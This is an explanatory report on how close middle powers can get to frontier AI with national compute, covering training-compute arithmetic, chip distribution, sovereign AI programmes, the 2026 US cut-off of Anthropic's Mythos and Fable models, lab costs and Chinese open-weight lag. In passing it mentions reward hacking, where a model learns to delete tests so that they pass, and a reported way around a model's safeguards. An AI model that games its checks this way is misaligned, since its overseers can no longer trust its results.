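# How close middle powers can get to frontier AI with national compute

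## What it means to be close to the frontier

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. A handful of American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest ones, and a group of Chinese companies follows closely. Other countries mostly rent access to these systems or download the ones whose developers publish them. Many governments dislike depending on foreign AI and have started sovereign AI programmes, which are government-backed efforts to reduce that dependence by building computing power, models or datasets. Forecasting how far these programmes can go means estimating whether a middle power (a country with substantial wealth or technical capacity that is neither the United States nor China) can train models near the frontier on computing power it controls, and how far behind it would stay.

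"Near" is the hard word there, and giving it a meaning takes some knowledge of how developers make these models.

### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers; the largest models have trillions of them. Training from scratch starts with random parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model. At each step, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true token more likely. Over enough text, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

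A model fresh from pretraining continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further. Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on examples for a particular language, task or domain. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming job, a checker scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Fine-tuning costs little compared with pretraining and works on any model whose parameters are available. A government can therefore get a decent model in its own language by fine-tuning an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The government can keep that model, but it will not have learned how to produce a successor.

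The inputs to compare across countries are computing power, researchers and data, because a shortage of any of them can hold a developer back. Computing power limits how many parameters a model can have and how much text it can train on. Researchers with better methods need fewer chips to reach the same capability, an effect known as algorithmic progress. Data limits what a model can learn. Much of the public web is open to everyone, but records of how people use a popular AI product, and tasks that experts write for reinforcement learning, tend to belong to companies with many users and a lot of money.

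These inputs partly substitute for each other, and they also compound, since researchers with more chips can test more ideas. This is one reason to distinguish the final training run, the computation that produces the released model, from the experiments and failed attempts before it. A country might have enough chips for the final run but too few for the experiments needed to design it. Most international comparisons still start with computing power, which is the easiest of the three inputs to count and buy, and also the easiest for another government to withhold.

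### Counting computation

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into a model, and the conversion from hardware is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

One example is A.X K1, a Korean model that a consortium led by SK Telecom released in December 2025. According to the database behind *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the model was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens of text and code for about 73 days, using 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips at first and 1,536 later. An H200 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. Running at full speed for 73 days (6.3 million seconds), 1,024 chips would have performed 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 1,536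 chips would have performed 9.7 × 10²⁴.

No cluster runs at full speed, because chips wait for memory and for one another, and some of them fail. We can estimate the loss from the compute that training needed. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token. A.X K1 is a mixture of experts, which has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them on any one token. If the consortium ran its 10 trillion tokens of text through the model once, training needed about 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and utilisation was between 20% and 30%. (It trained in an 8-bit format, in which the chip's peak is twice as high, so utilisation against that peak was half as high.) A US rule of January 2025 put the most advanced closed models under export control if their training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). That is about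 fifty times A.X K1's total, and the leading American runs have since passed it.

Countries and companies own many different chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, does this by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal in practice. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while plain 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

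National compute is AI computing power that a government owns, funds or can direct. It does not include foreign-run data centres that are merely located in the country. A developer can reach the frontier without owning its chips. As of early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used and rented the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. A middle power could rent too, but renting from an American company exposes it to American law, an exposure that sovereign AI programmes aim to reduce.

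### Two measures of distance

One measure of how close a model is to the frontier is its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) as a share of the best model's score. If the best model scores 80 and a national model scores 72, the national model has reached 90% of the frontier. The other measure is lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a capability level and another developer's model reaching the same level. If a frontier model first scored 72 ten months before the national model did, the lag is ten months.

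A developer's share of the best model's score is easy to compute but can be very misleading. Suppose the best model passes 90 points on a test in January and reaches 95 in December, near the top of what the test can measure. A developer who reaches 90 that December has about 95% of the best score but is eleven months behind. On a hard test, the share can make a developer look further behind than it is. Woodward and Rogoyski report results from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company network as the best one eighteen months before. A developer eighteen months behind would have about 17% of the top score on that test, but could have well over 90% of the top score on a school-level quiz.

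The choice of test matters as much as its difficulty. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These are three of the results that Woodward and Rogoyski give, set against the strongest closed American models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models | Kimi K3 as a share |
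| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full control of the target program, out of 41 software flaws | 0 | 20 on average | 0% |
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated network | 17 | 28.5 | 60% |
| Attempts, out of 10, that completed the whole network | 1 | 6 or 7 | about 15% |

So one model, in one assessment of one skill, stood at 0%, 15% or 60% of the frontier. (The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is with what those models can do at most, and ordinary customers get less.)

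Measuring lag requires scores for old and new models on the same test, and it usually relies on public release dates, which ignore whatever the leading labs are using in house. A follower can also train towards a popular test and look closer than it is. Still, months are comparable across tests in a way that percentages are not, and they are useful to a minister because a country nine months behind can do today what the leaders could do nine months ago. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argue that how much a lag harms a country depends on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading models are than those a country could get at little cost, such as open-source ones. A nine-month lag is a nuisance when progress is slow and good substitutes exist, but it could be very serious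 if progress is fast and there are no good substitutes.

### Who has the computing power

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power that chipmakers have delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% went to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. The estimate rests largely on customs records, which work well here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and ship them from there. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, says the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

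Taken together, the countries outside the United States and China are not short of chips in absolute terms. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts the computing capacity of the 60-odd largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, at about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's total. That implies a world total of around 44 million, so these countries' 18% share would be around 8 million, some five thousand times the cluster that trained A.X K1. This estimate is rough because the 18% and the world total are based on different definitions.

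Little of this is national compute. The chips are spread across dozens of countries, and many belong to American cloud companies, which often build abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its ownership data do not record where the chips are, and its import data do not record who owns them, so neither can be used to determine the national compute of France or Japan. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older estimate that covers only large AI clusters, gives the rest of the world a smaller share. It puts the United States at about 75% of total performance and China at 15%, and describes the roles of the UK, Germany and Japan as marginal. The often repeated claim that two countries hold 90% of AI computing power matches those figures.

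The Chinese figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total. Some of those chips probably passed through third countries and may be counted as those countries' imports. If so, the true figure for everyone else is a little under 18%.

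All these shares also shrink over time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. A government that wants to keep a constant share of new capacity has to double the computing power it buys at the same pace, and a cluster that is large when parliament approves the money may be ordinary by the time it is running.

### What governments are building

The CNAS Sovereign AI Index is the broadest count of government AI efforts outside the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months.

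The count is a better measure of interest than of capacity. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) requires a project to have a documented government commitment, an explicit national purpose and some real public contribution, but the minimum is only $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and datasets. Computing projects must be located in the country or region but may run on hardware that a foreign vendor operates, so the index is looser than the definition of national compute above. Money is much more concentrated than projects are. Ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed government spending, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan for nearly two-thirds, although those totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

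Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects in the index, models 32% and datasets 9%. About 40% of the model projects, the highest share so far, train from scratch, which CNAS defines as producing new base weights. The index's web page counts 21 such projects out of approximately 63, or a third. The two figures agree if the 40% includes projects that both train from scratch and adapt a foreign model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by index co-author Pablo Chavez, counts four of these mixed projects in the January 2026 data, and names Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as the countries whose from-scratch projects aim at the frontier.

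CNAS judges that all the models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts are a crude guide to capability, since a small recent model can beat a large old one, but a forty-fold difference reflects a real difference in training budgets.

Most other model projects fine-tune an existing open-weight model from another developer. Of the 25 projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning is cheap and works, but it depends on foreign companies continuing to release their models. Chavez notes that Meta has called its newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba, whose Qwen models several governments use, has also signalled a more closed approach.

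### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 governments saw what dependence can mean. Anthropic had two top models at the time, and it offered the stronger one, Mythos 5, only to selected customers because of its hacking abilities. It had released Fable 5, a limited version, to the general public that same week, as AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes. Less than two weeks earlier, according to Winter-Levy, the company had announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

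On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". Press reports said the order was prompted by a newly discovered way around the models' safeguards, which exposed their full ability to find software flaws and write attack code. Anthropic said it disagreed with the government. It had no quick way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

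The reaction abroad was immediate. Fortune (2026) wrote that Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" for the first time. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, published *Dependence Day* (2026), a note that treated the episode as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. According to ActuIA, two former ministers in Britain pointed out that hospitals and researchers had been using the model. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla, quoted by Techstrong IT, granted that the American security concerns were legitimate but objected that Europe could not keep building on access "that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government".

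The restrictions did not last. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, Anthropic restored Fable internationally with tighter safeguards. The administration also pressed OpenAI into limiting the release of GPT-5.6 but later lifted that restriction.

Nineteen days is not long, but Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think the precedent matters more than the duration. The US government acted without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Customers had no warning and usually no contractual remedy. Legal commentators they cite regard it as the first use of export controls against access to a running model, rather than against shipments of chips or transfers of model weights. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite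 navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite the alliance.

Nearly all the projects in the CNAS index predate the June order, and the busiest half-year for new ones was the second half of 2025, so the order did not create the demand for sovereign AI. But a risk that ministries had treated as hypothetical had now happened to allies, within a day. The order also made the aim more specific. The allies had lost a frontier model, Mythos, and chips for training and a supply of older models would not have replaced it in June.

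How much national compute would protect a country against a repeat is less clear than the speeches suggested. Nobody can send a letter to switch off a model that a country has trained itself and runs on its own machines. But Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and American export controls applied to chips years before they applied to models. A government that trains a model at home on Nvidia hardware keeps that model but still needs Washington's consent to buy the chips for the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states with little existing capability can realistically control where and how models run and what data goes into them, but they think only a handful of countries can train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

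## What the leading American labs' models need

The leading American labs do not publish how much computation goes into their best models, so the figures for frontier models of 2025 and 2026 are outsiders' estimates. Many could be wrong by a factor of two or three. They are still useful for comparison, because most national programmes are behind the leading labs by a factor of a hundred or more.

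### The final training run

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). That July, xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and lists as the largest known training run. That is roughly 250 times the training compute of Korea's A.X K1.

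The list includes only known training runs, and a larger one could easily be missing. Outsiders can study xAI's big data centres in some detail, but they have had little data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

If a developer has published a model's parameter and token counts, or details of the hardware have leaked, analysts can estimate the training computation with the same arithmetic as for A.X K1. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, leaked data pointed to about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the cluster would have performed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed, or 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ at 35–40% utilisation. When neither kind of information is available, Epoch AI uses the model's benchmark scores and the developer's computing resources to judge whether the run probably passed a given threshold. This is weak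 evidence about any one model, since a lab with better methods gets the same scores from less computation.

Growth in these runs was uneven. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from late 2025, notes that each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, a pattern that would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP. Instead, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only months before. Epoch AI's Josh You says in the article that a 10²⁷ FLOP run needs at least 200,000 chips, and OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. Using nearly half of them for three months would have left too few for its users and experiments. Reinforcement learning on an existing model was also giving comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

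That forecast now looks too cautious, though nobody outside the labs can prove it. The specific figure in circulation for a 2026 model is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and it is one forum author's inference. The author attaches it, with a "probably", to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The reasoning starts from the guess that each leading lab had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing power in late 2025 and could spare about 300 megawatts for one pretraining run. That much power supports about 200,000 H100s, each performing 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers. Over three months (7.9 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

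200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 7.9 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This calculation estimates what a lab of that size could have done, using no data from Mythos itself, and its inputs are uncertain. With 100,000 chips, two months and 25% utilisation, the estimate falls to 2.6 × 10²⁶. With 300,000 chips, four months and 50% utilisation, it rises to about 3 × 10²⁷. Another contributor to the same forum first guessed 10²⁷ for Mythos, then lowered it to about 5 × 10²⁶.

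A figure near 10²⁷ is still believable for two reasons. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a year of growth at that rate from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026. The constraint that You described had also loosened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled during 2025, so 200,000 H100s went from about half of it to about a ninth.

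Pretraining is also only part of the final run. Transformer reported that the cost of the later training stages was approaching that of pretraining. If so, a model with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining could have taken up to twice that in all. About 10²⁷ FLOP is a reasonable reference figure for a 2026 frontier model, with a plausible range from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American export rule, by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

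A country with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are a poor choice. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, and chip performance for the same money grows about 1.35 times a year. A developer who starts earlier therefore gets more training days but locks in older methods and hardware. For a fixed finishing date, the useful output of a run of length T is proportional to T × e^(−gT), where g is the combined rate of improvement, ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year. Output is largest when T = 1/g, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Stretching a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP from three months to nine cuts the number of H100s needed from 200,000 to about 67,000, but delays the first tests of the model by six months.

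### Computing power beyond the final run

A lab uses most of its chips for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five American labs were using for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. The table shows those estimates alongside the main evidence, most of which comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

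| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 GW of capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's total, with a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo putting it at 1.4 GW; known data centres |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's total, with a guess at the lab's share |
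| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its Colossus data centres |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best founded, because the company disclosed its power capacity for three years running and a separate estimate from its reported cloud bill gives a broadly similar answer. The estimate for DeepMind depends on how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and older products such as recommendation systems. Google has disclosed only part of that split. The range is wide enough that DeepMind could have had more compute than OpenAI or considerably less.

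SpaceXAI has the least computing power of the labs in the table, but it made the largest known training run by spending an unusually large share of its chips on one model, Grok 4. According to Transformer, reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5, which was a smaller model. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to force its way to a result: "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." In May 2026 SpaceXAI rented its whole first Colossus data centre to Anthropic.

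OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between serving its roughly one billion users and research and development. Epoch AI estimates that most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments, and a minority to the final training runs of released models. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1,743,000 during 2025, it averaged about 900,000. A final training run that occupies 200,000 H100s for three months uses 50,000 chip-years, which is about 6% of that year's total and 11% of the research half. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, or about $18,000 per H100-equivalent per year, so such a run would have cost it around $900 million.

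A billion dollars might pay for the final training run of a frontier model. Whether a newcomer could build one for that much depends on how much of the experimental work it can skip, and the evidence conflicts. A newcomer does not have to serve a billion people, which removes half the cost, and it can copy published methods without repeating the failures behind them. Chinese labs have trained strong models on far smaller budgets. But the leading labs keep their best methods secret, and a recipe that works at small scale can fail at a large one. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said that experiments are essential because a lab needs to be confident in the algorithm before it commits the compute for a large run.

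A newcomer needs less research compute than OpenAI, but probably several times as much as its final training run uses. If experiments used three times as much compute as the final run, the project would need 200,000 H100-equivalents for a full year, which would cost about $3.6 billion at OpenAI's 2025 prices. The multiplier of three is a guess, and the total changes in proportion to it.

### Spending and data centres

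Anthropic's accounts show how fast the cost of staying at the frontier has risen. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts that quarter at $9.86 billion, more than the first two quarters combined, and the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they are an upper limit on what Anthropic spends to make models.

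Revenue pays for much of this spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for its stock market listing, that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion that quarter and had an operating loss of $567 million. The same filing lists $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A lab with paying customers can sign contracts of that size and show its sales to lenders, while a national programme starts without customers and has to ask parliament for every funding increase.

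Money also does not guarantee access to chips. Anthropic blamed its falling margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than its regular supply. In the spring, it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in the hourly price of AI chips. A middle power renting chips on the open market would be bidding against both companies.

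The data centres have grown at a similar pace. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the largest AI supercomputer in the world in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and a 300-megawatt power supply. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which held the record for a time, has computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest. In May its owner was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but the site may not have reached that target.

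In early 2025 Colossus had 200,000 chips, the same number as in the forum author's calculation, so it gives an idea of the machine behind one 2026 frontier model. Its hardware cost $7 billion, and it used as much power as 250,000 American households. Several middle powers could afford this, but putting all the chips in one place is harder. One model can be trained across several data centres, but Transformer describes this as less efficient, so ten university clusters of 20,000 chips each are less useful than a single cluster of 200,000.

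### Researchers and what they know

Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That implies about 5,300 employees at an average of nearly $1.3 million a year. Share awards probably make up much of that, and a fast-rising share price inflates their value, so the average is a poor guide to what a researcher would accept in cash. Before the listing, Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending.

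Other labs' staff are harder to count. Since 2023, estimates of OpenAI's headcount from press reports and market research firms have differed by about a factor of two.

Many of Anthropic's 5,300 people sell products, write contracts or look after customers. A national lab with no large business would need people to prepare data, design and run pretraining, build reinforcement learning tasks, test models and keep the cluster working. A thousand is a reasonable guess for a lab that wants to compete, and at Anthropic's average pay they would cost about $1.3 billion a year. Public pay scales in most countries are far below that average.

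Newcomers cannot learn the work from papers alone, which helps explain the high pay. Much of a lab's expertise is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. An engineer who has watched several large training runs can tell from the early error curves that one is about to fail, and knows which of a dozen possible causes to check first. A data team remembers which filters looked sensible but made the model worse. Papers describe the version that worked and leave out the many that failed, partly from habit and partly because a list of failures would save competitors a lot of money. Tacit knowledge spreads when people change employers or when newcomers work beside someone who has it.

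Meta had ample money and chips. It owned roughly 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but was still trying to catch up. It responded by recruiting top researchers. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg personally delivered soup to them, offered them enormous pay packages and promised Meta's new lab as much computing power as anyone in the industry. Meta seems to have thought that its chips were not enough, though one company's hiring spree does not show that people matter more than chips.

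A middle power has one advantage here because many of the researchers in American labs are foreigners, and some would like to go home. They will want chips to work with when they arrive, so hiring them before the cluster exists is difficult, but it is also difficult to find a good use for a cluster without them. Relying on these researchers also carries a legal risk, since the June order at first covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

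Headcount also understates how much work the labs get done. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Because agents write and run experiments, the limit on the labs' work shifts partly from engineers to computing power. A national lab can rent the same kind of agent to make a small team more productive, but it would then be building its independent model with tools that a foreign government can cut off.

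### Data

The forum author's 10²⁷-scale model would have about 1.3 trillion parameters active on each token and would train on about 160 trillion tokens, compared with 10 trillion for A.X K1. Training it would take about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (6 × 1.3 trillion × 160 trillion). The author assumes that about 200 trillion tokens of unique training data exist, perhaps half of them text and the rest images, audio and video. Both token counts are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a 2026 frontier model already uses most of the available data, and larger models will have to repeat data or find new kinds.

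Public text is the input where a newcomer has the smallest disadvantage, and most of the work is cleaning it. Developers throw away most of what they collect, remove duplicates, and choose how much code, mathematics and each language to include. These choices greatly affect the model, and the leading labs treat their filters as trade secrets. Governments can also open sources that foreign labs lack, such as national library holdings, broadcasters' archives and court records. These improve a model's knowledge of the country and its language, but even a large national archive is small beside 160 trillion tokens and does little for the model's programming ability.

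Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. A developer may have a model rephrase a web page as questions and answers, or attempt a mathematics problem a hundred times and keep only the solutions that a checker accepts. Checked solutions can teach a model more than its developer could have written down. The quality of synthetic data depends on the model that writes it, so the labs with the strongest models make the best synthetic data. A follower can use distillation, which means training on the outputs of someone else's stronger model, but this recreates the dependence that a sovereign programme is meant to end. The American labs' terms of use also forbid using their models' outputs to build competing models.

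Reinforcement learning requires environments, each consisting of a task, a place where the model can act on it, and a way of scoring the result. One environment might contain a copy of a company's software with a bug in it, a shell in which the model can edit and run the code, and tests that pass only when the bug is gone. Others imitate a spreadsheet, an online shop or a week of an accountant's work. Labs build some environments themselves and buy many from specialist firms, which hire programmers, lawyers and doctors to write the tasks. Scoring is the difficult part. If a model can pass the tests by deleting them, training will teach it to delete tests, so good environments need a lot of checking by people who know the field.

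Anyone with a budget can buy environments on this market, and a middle power with good engineers and professionals could also make its own. It cannot buy the labs' private environments, which reflect years of finding out where their models fail. The labs do not publish what they spend on them.

User logs are the hardest input to obtain. When someone rejects an answer, rephrases a request, or lets a coding agent work for an hour and then undoes the result, the developer can learn from the record what people want and where the model goes wrong. OpenAI has around a billion users producing such records every day, though privacy law and users' settings limit what it may train on. The developer of a new national model starts with almost no such records. Putting the model into schools, tax offices and hospitals would produce some, but only if staff prefer it to the foreign tools they already have,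 and the model will be worse than those tools at first.

### What one 2026 frontier model takes

The list below describes a project to build one model as good as the best in 2026, with no plan to serve it to a large public.

| Input | Rough requirement | How firm the figure is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training run | 10²⁷ FLOP, within a range of 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ | Inference; no lab has confirmed it |
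| Chips for that run | 200,000 H100-equivalents for three months, or 67,000 for nine | Follows from the run size at 40% utilisation |
| Site | 300 MW and about $7 billion of hardware, in one place | Good; matches Colossus in March 2025 |
| Research computing | Perhaps three times the final run; OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025 | The multiplier is a guess |
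| Rented cost of all computing | Around $3.6 billion, of which the final run is $0.9 billion | Uses OpenAI's 2025 prices, which have since risen |
| Staff | About 1,000 specialists, at up to $1.3 billion a year | Pay from Kabir; the number is a guess |
| Pretraining data | About 160 trillion tokens | One forum author's assumption |
| Reinforcement learning environments | A large, varied and well-checked stock | No public figure |
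| User logs | As many as possible; OpenAI draws on about a billion users | A newcomer starts with almost none |

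## China's open-weight labs: near the frontier with less computing power

Some Chinese companies are closer to the frontier than that table would suggest. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, which ranked behind only the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a widely used index. Its final training run was probably about one-fiftieth the size of a 2026 frontier run. Moonshot and its Chinese rivals are the strongest evidence that a developer with far less compute can stay close to the frontier, though estimates of the gap vary depending on who measures it.

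### How many months behind

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best American model's score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. By this measure, China has lagged the United States by seven months on average. The lag has ranged from four months to 14, and it reached 14 because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

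A newer calculation by Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months for January to May 2026. This is close to comparing Chinese with American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The newer calculation uses a looser rule than the earlier one, counting an open model as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI requires a higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so K2.6 started five months behind, and its lag grew by a day each day until a better open model appeared.

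The shortest estimates come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another average over benchmarks. The calculation, as yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets it out, starts from an open model with score S and release date D:

lag = D − (the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more)

This gives a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, a later model from Z.ai. These figures measure the lag only on release days, when it is shortest. If a lab released a model every four months and each was three months behind at release, its average lag over all days would be five months.

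Estimating the gap from scores can also give implausibly small answers. According to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K3 scored 57.1, against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If no closed model had reached 57.1 before Fable 5 came out in June, K3 was five weeks behind. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, was very impressed by K3 but still estimated on Interconnects that the gap was three to five months.

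Open models lag further on harder tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found them four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI thinks this may be because developers of open models tune more heavily to the public tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October 2026. All these figures leave out models that American labs keep to themselves. For the second half of 2026, a fair estimate of the lag is three to five months on public tests and perhaps six to ten on work that developers cannot practise for.

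### How they saved computing power

Epoch AI's database has a training-compute estimate and an index score for several of these models. The compute estimates for the American models are speculative, while those for the Chinese models are based mostly on published details.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
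| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

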